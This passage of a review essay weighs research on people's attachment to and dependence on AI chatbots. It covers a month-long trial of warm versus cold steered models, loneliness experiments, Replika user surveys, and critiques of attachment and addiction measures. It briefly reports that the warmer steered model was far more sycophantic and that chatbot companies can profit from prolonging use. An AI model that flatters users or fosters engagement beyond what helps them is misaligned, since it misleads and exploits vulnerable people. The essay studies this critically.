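| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
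| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

These differences would probably be smaller in a comparison with an ordinary chatbot, because the cold models were designed to be aloof. Still, the results support the claim that humanlike behaviour affects how people feel about a chatbot. Warmth added little practical value, and people did not need it to confide. Comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all the groups, which fits the story of Weizenbaum's secretary.

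### Appeal faded while sadness grew

After the first conversation, participants found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants grew bored with the warm models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, but they also came to enjoy the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19. A developer who compared the two after one conversation would see almost three times the advantage that remained after a month.

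Personal topics also made the model more likeable and engaging at first, but most of that advantage wore off. Over the whole month, participants rated personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones.

By contrast, participants' average agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which they rated every Friday, rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups. It rose faster with warmer models, by an extra 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ, so the gap between the warmest and coldest models widened by about 1.2 points a week. Participants felt less understood over the same period, although they still felt more understood by warm models. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships, but that connection and understanding usually deepen as it does.

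Appeal, attachment, friendliness and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5. The warmest model scored lower on all four. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the theory that robots become unsettling when they look almost human. Strong emotional displays and claims of lived experience may put people off when they know they are talking to a program. If so, more humanlike behaviour does not always create more attachment, and a company that toned down a gushing chatbot could make users more attached to it. The median chatbot of 2025, at about 0.27, was on the rising side of the curve, so a little more warmth would probably increase attachment.

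### The goodbye test

People do not always report their feelings accurately, so Kirk and colleagues also tested participants' behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

In the four-week trial, 44% of participants said goodbye to the model. The rate was highest for moderately warm models, but warm and cold models did not differ significantly on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth.

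Nass's research suggests the objection that people may say goodbye to a chatbot simply out of politeness. The single-session trial helps to check this. Kirk and colleagues describe participants as "twice as likely" to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but they base this on an odds ratio of 2.02. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The 44% rate after a month gives odds of 0.79, and half those odds correspond to a rate of about 28% after one session. A goodbye was therefore about 1.6 times as likely after a month. If courtesy and curiosity produce a rate of roughly 28% after one session, they could account for well over half of the goodbyes in the longer trial.

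The remaining goodbyes may reflect attachment as well as manners. Participants who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who did not (66 points versus 36). The level of warmth also affected goodbyes only in the four-week trial, which fits Horton and Wohl's prediction that bonds need repeated contact. But people may also feel more obliged to say goodbye after twenty sessions.

### Friends, tools and conscious machines

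On average, participants still saw the model as more of a tool than a friend. Warmth moved their ratings 14.5 points towards "friend", the largest difference in the table, and this shift had already happened by the end of the first week. Personal topics added 5.7 points and memory added 3.

Memory otherwise made little difference, even though participants noticed it. They rated how well the model remembered earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 when it had a memory and 33 when it did not. Among participants whose model had no memory, those who talked to warm models gave ratings 13 points higher than those who talked to cold ones. Warmth seems to have made people feel remembered by a model that had no record of their earlier conversations, which may explain why actual memory added so little.

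The experiment also changed opinions about AI in general. After a month with a warm model, participants said that AI assistants seemed more conscious when they used them. They also moved about 5 points towards believing that AI really is conscious, has feelings and is self-aware, though most still did not believe it. A single session had no significant effect on that belief a month later. Nass's participants could treat a computer politely without changing their minds about what it was, but a month of warm conversation apparently does change some people's minds a little.

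### No gain in emotional or social health

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connections before and after the trial. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference in emotional health between participants who used warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. The difference in social health was 0.04, and neither difference was significant. The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected even a fairly small benefit or harm from warmth.

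Warm models improved people's mood more during a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly lower emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with participants in the single-session trial, the policy group had improved and the personal group had not changed. The researchers therefore suspect that people who discussed personal matters missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed, though this relies on the weaker comparison between trials.

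These results show that a warm chatbot was no better for people than a cold one. They are much weaker evidence on whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use no chatbot.

### Liking, wanting and the number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using the distinction between liking and wanting, which addiction researchers also use. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants found the model after each conversation, and wanting by how sad participants felt on Fridays. They then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

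| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signals of dependency in the 23.0% whose wanting rose as their liking fell. This pattern was more common with warm models than with cold ones (odds ratio 1.28). They convert this into a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected. It is 1 divided by the difference between the two rates.

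The reported figures fit a rate of about 21% among people who talked to cold models, which gives odds of 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying these odds by 1.28 gives 0.340, which corresponds to a rate of 0.340 / 1.340, or about 25.4%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23, so for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more shows the pattern. The model's warmth doesn't change whether the other 22 show it, and four or five of them would show it with either model.

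The number was also 23 for personal topics compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a warm model and personal topics compared with people who had neither, which fits an increase from about 18% to 27%. This last comparison is the closest to how people use companion apps.

"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted, because their main classification used only the direction of each trend. It grouped people whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly with people who became miserable. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show both by chance. The actual figure was 23%, and liking and wanting moved in the same direction more often than in opposite directions. The difference between warm and cold models is still evidence that warmth matters, but the 23% figure does not measure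 how many users are becoming dependent.

The published summary of Gausen's (2025) talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, refers to "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen is a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, where several of Kirk's co-authors work. The trial supports a weaker claim. Participants said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether they did.

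### Whether the results show attachment

Sadness at the end of a study can have ordinary causes. Participants earned £12 an hour, and 93% said they enjoyed taking part. Some may have been sorry to lose the money, the routine or a pleasant break in the day. These explanations cannot account for the six-point gap between warm and cold models, because both groups had the same pay and routine. They may account for much of the overall level of sadness, and for part of the rise in every group.

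Enjoyment is a more plausible explanation of the gap in sadness, because participants liked the warm models more, and people are sorry when a good television series ends. But if enjoyment were the only cause, the gap in sadness should have shrunk as the gap in appeal did. Instead, it grew, which is the trial's best evidence that warmth creates something besides enjoyment.

Even this evidence is open to question, because the rise in sadness came mainly in the final week. For the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break for the weekend, but in the fourth it meant that the conversations were over for good, so participants were effectively answering a different question. A sceptic could say that the trend largely reflects that final Friday. A defender could reply that attachment should produce distress at a real separation, and that a weekend is too short to reveal it. Both readings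 fit the data. A longer trial with an unexpected break in the middle could help decide between them.

The sadness was also mild. The averages for people who did and did not say goodbye imply an overall score of about 49 out of 100, roughly halfway between strong disagreement and strong agreement. Distress at separation is also only one of the features that psychologists require for attachment in the strict sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with them but that the evidence falls short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Boles reports stronger reactions outside experiments, with some users grieving when an update changes their AI companion's personality. But those users chose a companion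 and kept using it, whereas the trial's participants were members of the public paid to talk to a model for a few minutes a day.

Warmth may also not be the only cause of the differences. When Kirk and colleagues ran standard tests on their steered model, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but the warm models were probably still more sycophantic than the cold ones. Participants may have felt understood partly because the model agreed with them. In political conversations, the model argued a fixed side of each issue and so had less room to agree, yet warmth increased its appeal about as much as in personal conversations. This suggests that agreement is not the whole explanation. An experiment that varied warmth and agreement separately over several weeks would test this better.

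The earlier finding that a friendly tone did not affect people's judgement of a quarrel is compatible with all this. A warm manner might do little to change a user's mind about the friend who cancelled and still make the user more likely to open the chat again. Kirk and colleagues could not observe that directly, because the goodbye was the only conversation their participants could choose to have in their own time.

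## The view that chatbots give real emotional support

The user may have opened the chat again after a bad day at work simply because the first conversation had helped. People who hold this view can accept that chatbots sometimes flatter or mislead. They argue that chatbots also comfort people, and that growing fond of a source of comfort is normal and often healthy. They compare a chatbot with the help the user would otherwise have had that evening, which may be none, rather than with a wise and patient friend.

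### Why people confide in chatbots

Fear of being judged stops many people from talking about their troubles. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 US adults on support after minor upsets, such as rude remarks and social slights. Some participants imagined the incident, while others discussed a real one with a chatbot or a person. They worried less about being judged when the support came from AI, and this improved their wellbeing. They also expected little empathy from AI, so its replies tended to exceed their expectations, which made the support seem more effective. The advantage of low expectations may fade as people get used to chatbots. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, participants felt less understood over time.

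People who worry about judgement also seem more likely to choose a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and say what they would expect from a human listener and from an AI. On average, they expected the human to be more supportive but more judgemental, and the AI to be better at keeping a confidence. Those who then chose to talk to an AI thought it would judge them less than a person would, while those who chose a person expected little difference. Participants may have been too trusting about confidentiality, since the company behind a chatbot can usually store what users write.

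Chatbots are also available at any hour. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that people valued this, along with anonymity and a safe place to vent, and that many turned to AI when the support around them felt insufficient. Experiments offer little evidence about availability because the researchers schedule the conversation and provide the human listener. This makes human support look more available than it often is, since a friend may be asleep or busy.

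### Feeling heard by a program

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The researchers separately varied who wrote the reply and who participants were told had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people felt equally heard by the AI and by people when the labels were accurate.

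Later research confirms that people respond better to support when they believe it comes from a human. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, and some were told that a person had written them. Those people found the replies more supportive and felt better after reading them. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), two experiments with 492 people found that AI created more closeness than a human partner in emotional conversations, but only when participants thought it was human.

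The label seems to matter less to people reading advice meant for someone else. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. In the first of two experiments, readers rated the quality of AI-written advice 4.02 out of 5 and human-written advice 3.58, and the label made no significant difference. However, the researchers had chosen the texts that sounded most human and excluded nearly a third of participants for misremembering their instructions.

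Users normally know that they are talking to a chatbot, so the most relevant experiments are those that tell participants truthfully whether a reply comes from a human or an AI. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four such studies and let participants choose which would reply. Participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies as more empathetic and felt more heard by them. In the most realistic study, 148 people wrote about six situations from their own lives and later received replies from the sources they had chosen. The AI's advantage was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The advantage was also small in a study that used carefully selected human replies, some from trained crisis responders, but much larger when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human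 replies.

Wenger and colleagues' participants rated AI replies only when they had asked for one. Shi and colleagues removed this source of bias by asking people which partner they wanted and then assigning one at random. Participants spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or another participant. They rated AI support as better than human support only if they had originally wanted AI. The favourable view therefore holds best for people who want to talk to a chatbot. But a conversation with AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whichever partner they had originally wanted.

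The human listeners in these experiments were strangers, sometimes trained but often not. A chatbot that matches a stranger may still be a poor substitute for a friend who knows the user's history. "Feeling heard" also usually includes feeling validated, as it does in Yin and colleagues' definition, so part of the comfort may come from agreement. The chatbot in the quarrel could have acknowledged that a cancelled weekend hurts without calling the friend inconsiderate, but users might score both replies the same on a questionnaire about feeling heard.

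### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbot users with people who used no chatbot, which Kirk and colleagues did not do. In an April 2023 experiment, participants spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. The chatbot, "Jessie", ran on a version of GPT-3.

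| Activity | Participants | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The paper concludes that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did and better than YouTube. The chatbot clearly did better than sitting alone with nothing to do, but the groups were too small to establish that it matched a person or beat YouTube. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot and 7.1 with a person, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of almost 7 points either way on that 0.3-point difference. The chatbot's lead over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5.

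A larger experiment with 1,381 people gives better evidence that the chatbot's manner matters. De Freitas and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-4, three sets of instructions. The version instructed to act as a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and the formal, unemotional assistant reduced it by 2.1. The third version, which could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, made no significant difference. Participants' ratings of how heard they felt followed the same order, at 71, 25 and 12 out of 100. These ratings statistically explained more of the reduction in loneliness than ratings of the chatbot's competence did. The instructions changed many things at once, so the experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does not isolate its effect.

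Asking participants about loneliness before the conversation might have led them to guess that the researchers hoped to see it fall. In a further experiment with 713 people, De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked only afterwards. People who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot, so asking beforehand evidently did not create the effect.

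### Whether the relief lasts until the next day

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in 2024. The analysis covered 314 people who talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day and 362 who only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each day's conversation. This was a small effect (*d* = 0.20, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores). The drop was largest on the first day and then held fairly steady, so people still benefited after the novelty had gone.

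There is little sign that the relief lasted into the next day. The published coefficients imply that loneliness before each conversation fell by about 1.35 points a day, compared with 1.42 among people who had no chatbot. Both groups became less lonely over the week, perhaps because someone was asking how they felt. The conversations seem to have added relief that wore off by the following day. Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger, accurately describes the finding as causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

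Defenders can accept that the relief is temporary, because even an hour of it matters to someone who is lonely every evening. But repeated relief may not make a person less lonely overall, and testing that requires studies lasting weeks or months.

Other studies also give reason for caution. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which loneliness fell less among people who texted an AI companion every day than among people who texted a randomly chosen human partner. The human pairs had briefly met in person, though, and the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier chats. The research survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study in which young adults vented to a chatbot, and neither their stress nor their perceived social support improved significantly. People can evidently feel better after a conversation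 without feeling more supported in their lives.

### What the Replika students reported

Surveys of people who already use companion apps are weaker evidence, although their results sound more impressive. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika in late 2021. On standard questionnaires, 90% counted as lonely and 90% reported medium to high social support. De Freitas and colleagues cite the study as showing that students felt strongly supported by Replika. However, the social support questionnaire measured how much interpersonal support students perceived in general, so a student with a devoted family could score highly even if Replika didn't help.

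In their written answers, about half of the students described Replika as a friend or companion, often because it was always there and did not judge them. Some 18% described something like therapy, and 24% credited it with changes in how they thought or behaved, such as handling stress better in a relationship. Another 37% reported none of these benefits. Thirty students said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Those accounts are a serious reason not to dismiss companion apps, even though nobody can know what would have happened without the app.

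The survey cannot show how often Replika helps the people who try it. Students could take part only if they had used it for more than a month, which ruled out anyone who had found it useless and deleted it in the first week. Maples and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be biased, and that they do not know whether the students started using Replika because they were lonely.

### Whether a one-sided bond can be good for someone

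De Freitas's claim that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself depends on what the attachment does for the person. In the interview with Boles, he said that the security and support it provides "can make you more resilient". This fits attachment theory, in which a secure bond gives a person the confidence to face difficulties elsewhere. His loneliness experiments did not test whether attachment builds resilience, because they measured how people felt rather than how they coped with later setbacks. De Freitas makes a more modest case in his *Wall Street Journal* essay *Can AI make us less lonely?*. He accepts that people may reasonably fear a retreat from human contact, but thinks society is handling loneliness badly enough that it should keep an open mind about "any tool that helps at all".

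That argument is strongest when the user would otherwise have no support, which may often not be the case. Raveendhran and Foulk cite research showing that people hesitate to ask for help because they underestimate how willing and helpful others would be. A user who turns to a chatbot after a bad day may have a friend who would gladly have talked to them.

A deeper disagreement is about simulated care. Wenger and colleagues summarise the argument of the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, who judge empathy by what it does for the person receiving it. They see little use in asking whether the empathy was "true" if that person feels comforted and cared for. AI does not tire of people's troubles and can reach those who have few other sources of support. The psychologist Anat Perry replies that human empathy is valuable partly because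 it takes effort, which shows the recipient that they matter to someone.

Wenger and colleagues' results support both sides. People felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, as we would expect if Perry is right. But participants also thought that the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been rating the AI as if it were a person, or they may have been responding to a sign of care when the AI did not care, in which case the comfort is real but depends partly on a mistake.

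Aristotle held that friends must wish each other well and know that the goodwill is returned, and he denied that anyone could be friends with wine, however much they loved it. By that standard, a user's bond with a chatbot is not friendship, assuming that the chatbot has no goodwill to return. The bond could still be good for the user, as a love of novels or of a childhood home can be.

Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment challenges even this. The machine would give people any experience they liked, such as making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to have friends, not just feel as if they did. A defender of chatbots can answer that users, unlike people in the tank, know what they are talking to and can still see their friends. But Rubin and colleagues' experiments suggest that Nozick was right about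 what people want, because the same words comforted people more when they believed a person had written them. That is a reason to prefer human care where it is available, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's comfort is worth having where it isn't.

Some critics object mainly to the business behind chatbots. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) accepts that companion apps may offer cheap and accessible support, but argues that they exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Therapists also charge for comfort, so charging cannot be the whole objection. *AI in Psychotherapy* (Neacșu, 2026) identifies a more important difference: therapists offer accountability and a two-way relationship, while companies can profit from keeping users talking even when stopping would be healthier. A user may therefore be right to feel comforted by a chatbot and still have good reason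 to distrust the company that runs it.

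## The view that users' own needs explain most of the effect

The user in the quarrel was upset before writing the first message, and came back after a bad day at work. On this view, those troubles explain more than the chatbot's replies do. Lonely and anxious people look for comfort and now often find it in a chatbot, so heavy users will tend to be worse off than other people even if chatbots do them no harm. Similarly, people in hospital are sicker than people outside it mainly because sick people go to hospital.

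People who hold this view also tend to object to the words "attachment" and "addiction", which they think researchers often apply to people who have merely found something useful or comforting.

### Who turns to a chatbot for help

Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half did, so people who use AI for such help are about one and a half times as likely to be severely distressed as AI users in general. A researcher could easily mistake that difference for harm caused by the chatbot.

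The same figures limit how much severe distress can explain. If one in ten AI users were severely distressed, which is only an assumption, about 85% of those who sought help would not be severely distressed. Milder needs, such as those that follow an ordinary bad day, would have to explain why these people sought help.

### What attachment would look like

Attachment theory began as John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth's account of how infants behave towards their caregivers. Psychologists later extended it to adult love and grief. Dolan lists the four functions of an attachment bond as closeness, a safe haven when upset, a secure base for exploring, and distress at separation.

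It is hard to observe whether users want to stay close to a chatbot, because it is always available on their phones. Regularly choosing it over an evening with friends might be a sign, but keeping it open all day to draft emails would not. Yang and Oshio (2025) looked for this desire in a pilot survey of 56 Chinese adults who had used AI, with questions such as "Who is the person you most like to spend time with?" They counted the 52% who chose AI for at least one of two such questions as seeking closeness to it. However, participants had to answer based on their interactions with generative AI, which made AI an obvious answer. Neuroscience News cautions that the findings do not mean people are forming genuine attachments to AI.

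A user who opens a chat after a bad day is treating the chatbot as a safe haven. Chatbots serve this function more clearly than the other functions of attachment, but seeking comfort from one is weak evidence of attachment by itself, since people also calm themselves with a bath or a favourite programme. An attachment is to a particular figure, so if a different chatbot would have done just as well, the user was probably relying on a service and had not formed a bond.

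A secure base gives a person the confidence to try things elsewhere. For example, the user might ring the friend to make up, knowing the chatbot would be there if the call went badly. Yang and Oshio measured this function partly by asking participants whom they would want to tell first about an achievement. That question has more to do with sharing good news than with taking risks, so a high score would not show that chatbots make people braver.

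The most striking evidence of attachment is distress at separation, which occurs mainly among devoted users of companion apps. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users on a Reddit forum described grief, anger and loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, likens these reactions to withdrawal, though not a kind that a clinician could diagnose. People who post about a loss are unlikely to be typical users, and some may have been angry only about losing a feature. Swearing at ChatGPT during an outage is probably a sign of annoyance rather than grief.

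How close users feel to a chatbot seems to depend a good deal on its type. According to *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The objection to the word "attachment" is therefore stronger for ordinary assistants than for companion apps.

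Some features of all chatbots fit attachment theory poorly. Yang and Oshio point out that an AI cannot choose to leave, so users have less reason to fear abandonment, and that it cannot offer touch, which is important to human bonds. Rabb, Law and colleagues, writing about robots, propose a spectrum from weak to strong attachment. The mild sadness in Kirk and colleagues' trial might count as weak attachment, but researchers could not then assume that those participants would grieve for the chatbot or draw strength from it, as people do in strong bonds.

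### When frequent use becomes addiction

Psychologists commonly look for six components of a behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity rather than a substance:

- salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour
- mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance: the person needs more and more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal: the person feels bad without it
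- conflict: it clashes with other people, other duties or the person's own wish to stop
- relapse: the person tries to stop and goes back to it

The list leaves out frequency of use. Someone who chats for two hours every evening may enjoy it, neglect nothing and barely think of it on holiday. A person who chats for only twenty minutes a day, but at three in the morning and after promising to stop, shows a more worrying pattern, yet would rank lower on a questionnaire about hours of use. Mood modification is also weak evidence by itself, because people listen to music to change their mood too. Dolan cites a 2017 paper in the journal *Addiction* that argued for strict criteria so that scientists would not mistake ordinary habits for disorders.

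Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes a study that found all six components of addiction across 318 posts, though not necessarily in any one teenager. The article also describes salience, one of the six, as a deepening emotional attachment to bots in place of people, which makes fondness for a chatbot part of the evidence for addiction.

Some researchers think the comparison with addiction is apt. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that chatbots, like the activities involved in recognised behavioural addictions, are always available and give rapid feedback at little social risk. These features could make a habit harder to break, but they do not show that a given user has lost control. Evidence of disruption to people's lives is more relevant. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a University of British Columbia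 statement about research by Karen Shen and colleagues, reports that some people have developed addictive patterns that affect their daily lives, and suggests that chatbot design may be partly to blame. Such cases are evidence that chatbot use can become a problem, but not that every frequent user is addicted.

### What researchers have actually measured

Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues wrote the review of 12 studies mentioned earlier, which found meaningful bonds but no proof of true attachment or a distinct addiction. The review appeared in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026 and, as Dolan reports, covers work from 2010 to 2025. Because the detailed logs of their original search had been lost, they verified each source against published records. They removed a doctoral dissertation and a healthcare survey that had no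 data on participants' relationships with AI, and added an overlooked study that combined app reviews with a survey of 66 users. Of the final 12 studies, ten were peer-reviewed and two were preprints.

The original search cannot be repeated exactly because its logs are missing, and the 12 studies are not an exhaustive set. A bigger limitation is that a study cannot establish whether users are attached if it wasn't designed to test for attachment. Maples and colleagues' survey of students who use Replika, one of the 12, used questionnaires on loneliness and social support rather than the four functions of attachment. The review is good evidence that researchers have used the terms "attachment" and "addiction" too freely, but much weaker evidence that users are not attached or addicted.

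*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, reached a similar conclusion about the terms. It searched two databases in July 2025 and narrowed 1,664 records to 37 studies of "problematic AI use". Some studies concerned compulsive use, others emotional dependence, and others people who let AI do too much of their thinking. A student who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who cannot sleep without saying goodnight to Replika could both count as "dependent" in these studies, although they have little in common.

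The questionnaires often add to the confusion. One combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", so a person could raise their score by having a favourite search tool. Researchers adapted other questionnaires from research on smartphones, social media and computers, and one study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Of six studies that defined the problem as emotional dependence, four measured addiction-like behaviour and only one clearly measured emotional dependence.

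*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed "light to moderate dependence". Such figures warrant caution. Unless we know which questions produced the score, it is hard to tell whether those users were in trouble or just used chatbots a lot.

Dagnino and colleagues suggest that much so-called dependence may be as harmless as relying on a calculator. But they also think that criteria borrowed from gambling and gaming addiction miss problems specific to chatbots, such as coming to prefer a chatbot to people. A user who slowly stopped ringing friends, but never tried and failed to cut down on chatbot use, might score low on an addiction scale, so poor measures can hide harm as well as exaggerate it.

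### Anxiety, loneliness and seeing AI as humanlike

Two surveys from China indicate roughly how closely personal needs are associated with problematic use. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang surveyed 504 users of conversational AI in March and April 2024. Attachment anxiety is a tendency to worry about rejection or abandonment in close relationships, and people can have it without being attached to a chatbot. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults recruited through online communities for AI companion users.

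The table shows how strongly each factor correlated with problematic use in Heng and Zhang's survey and with problematic emotional dependence in Liu and colleagues' survey. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Factor | Heng and Zhang | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | 0.48 | about 0.2 |
| Loneliness | not measured | 0.19 |
| Seeing AI as humanlike | 0.68 | 0.56 |
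| Feeling an emotional bond with AI | 0.80 | not measured separately |

In Liu and colleagues' survey, loneliness accounted for about 4% of the variation in dependence, and seeing the companion as humanlike accounted for about 31% (both figures are squared correlations). Loneliness was no longer significantly linked to dependence once the researchers controlled for how humanlike the companion seemed and how well it met users' psychological needs.

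This finding is evidence against the view that need explains most of the effect, but it does not refute it. Everyone in the survey already used AI products and belonged to communities devoted to AI companions. Loneliness might strongly influence who starts using a companion but only weakly predict which users become dependent on it. The survey cannot detect that first influence because it leaves out people who never started.

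The high correlations also partly reflect overlapping questions. Liu and colleagues counted agreement that the companion "really understands me as a person" as a sign of problematic dependence, and their measure of humanlikeness included the companion's ability to understand the user's emotions. Answers to similar questions will correlate even if neither perception causes a problem. The same may be true of Heng and Zhang's correlation of 0.80 between feeling a bond and problematic use. Their paper also contains reporting errors. Its abstract gives the sample as fifty-four people, and its counts of men and women add up to 509.

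Heng and Zhang found that attachment anxiety predicted problematic use only among people who strongly saw AI as humanlike. Among those who did not, the link was almost exactly zero. This suggests that need and humanlike behaviour work together, with anxious people at risk mainly when the chatbot seems like someone who could reassure them. Heng and Zhang treat seeing AI as humanlike as a stable tendency in the user, but they measured it with statements such as "I think AI is alive." In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using a warm model for a month moved people slightly towards that kind of belief, so the tendency may partly be an effect of the chatbot.

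Other surveys link emotional instability and poor self-control to chatbot use. Petrova (2025) reports in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* that people prone to negative emotions formed stronger bonds, although the bonds rested more on habit and trust than on deep feeling. For *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 Chinese undergraduates and tested whether loneliness leads to problematic use through social anxiety and self-control. Like Tian and colleagues, they collected all the answers at one time, so problematic use could instead lead to loneliness, or exam stress could cause the whole pattern.

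This weakness affects most of the field. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical studies, most of them one-off surveys, and rated none as strong evidence of cause and effect. Yan chose and rated the studies alone, so another reviewer might have graded some differently. Following people over time helps. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a page published by an app company, describes a 12-month study in which loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other.

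### How far need can explain the effect

Experiments rule out the strongest version of this view. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warm or cold models, so participants' needs cannot explain why those with warm models felt more understood and were sadder when the conversations ended.

But random assignment also removes the self-selection that this view is about. In everyday life, people who want comfort can choose to talk to a chatbot for as long as they like. The trial shows that design matters, but it cannot show how many of the heaviest everyday users were already struggling.

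Need could also make some people more sensitive to the same chatbot, but the evidence is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' full sample, dependence rose more steeply with need satisfaction among lonelier users, but the pattern was weaker and not significant among the 583 who mainly used one of five named companion platforms. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement swayed people of different ages and personalities about equally, though the experiments did not measure loneliness. Shi and colleagues' experiment gives this view better support, because participants found AI more supportive than a human only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. People's preferences can evidently change what they get from a conversation, but wanting to talk to an AI is not the same as being lonely.

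## What the research methods can and cannot show

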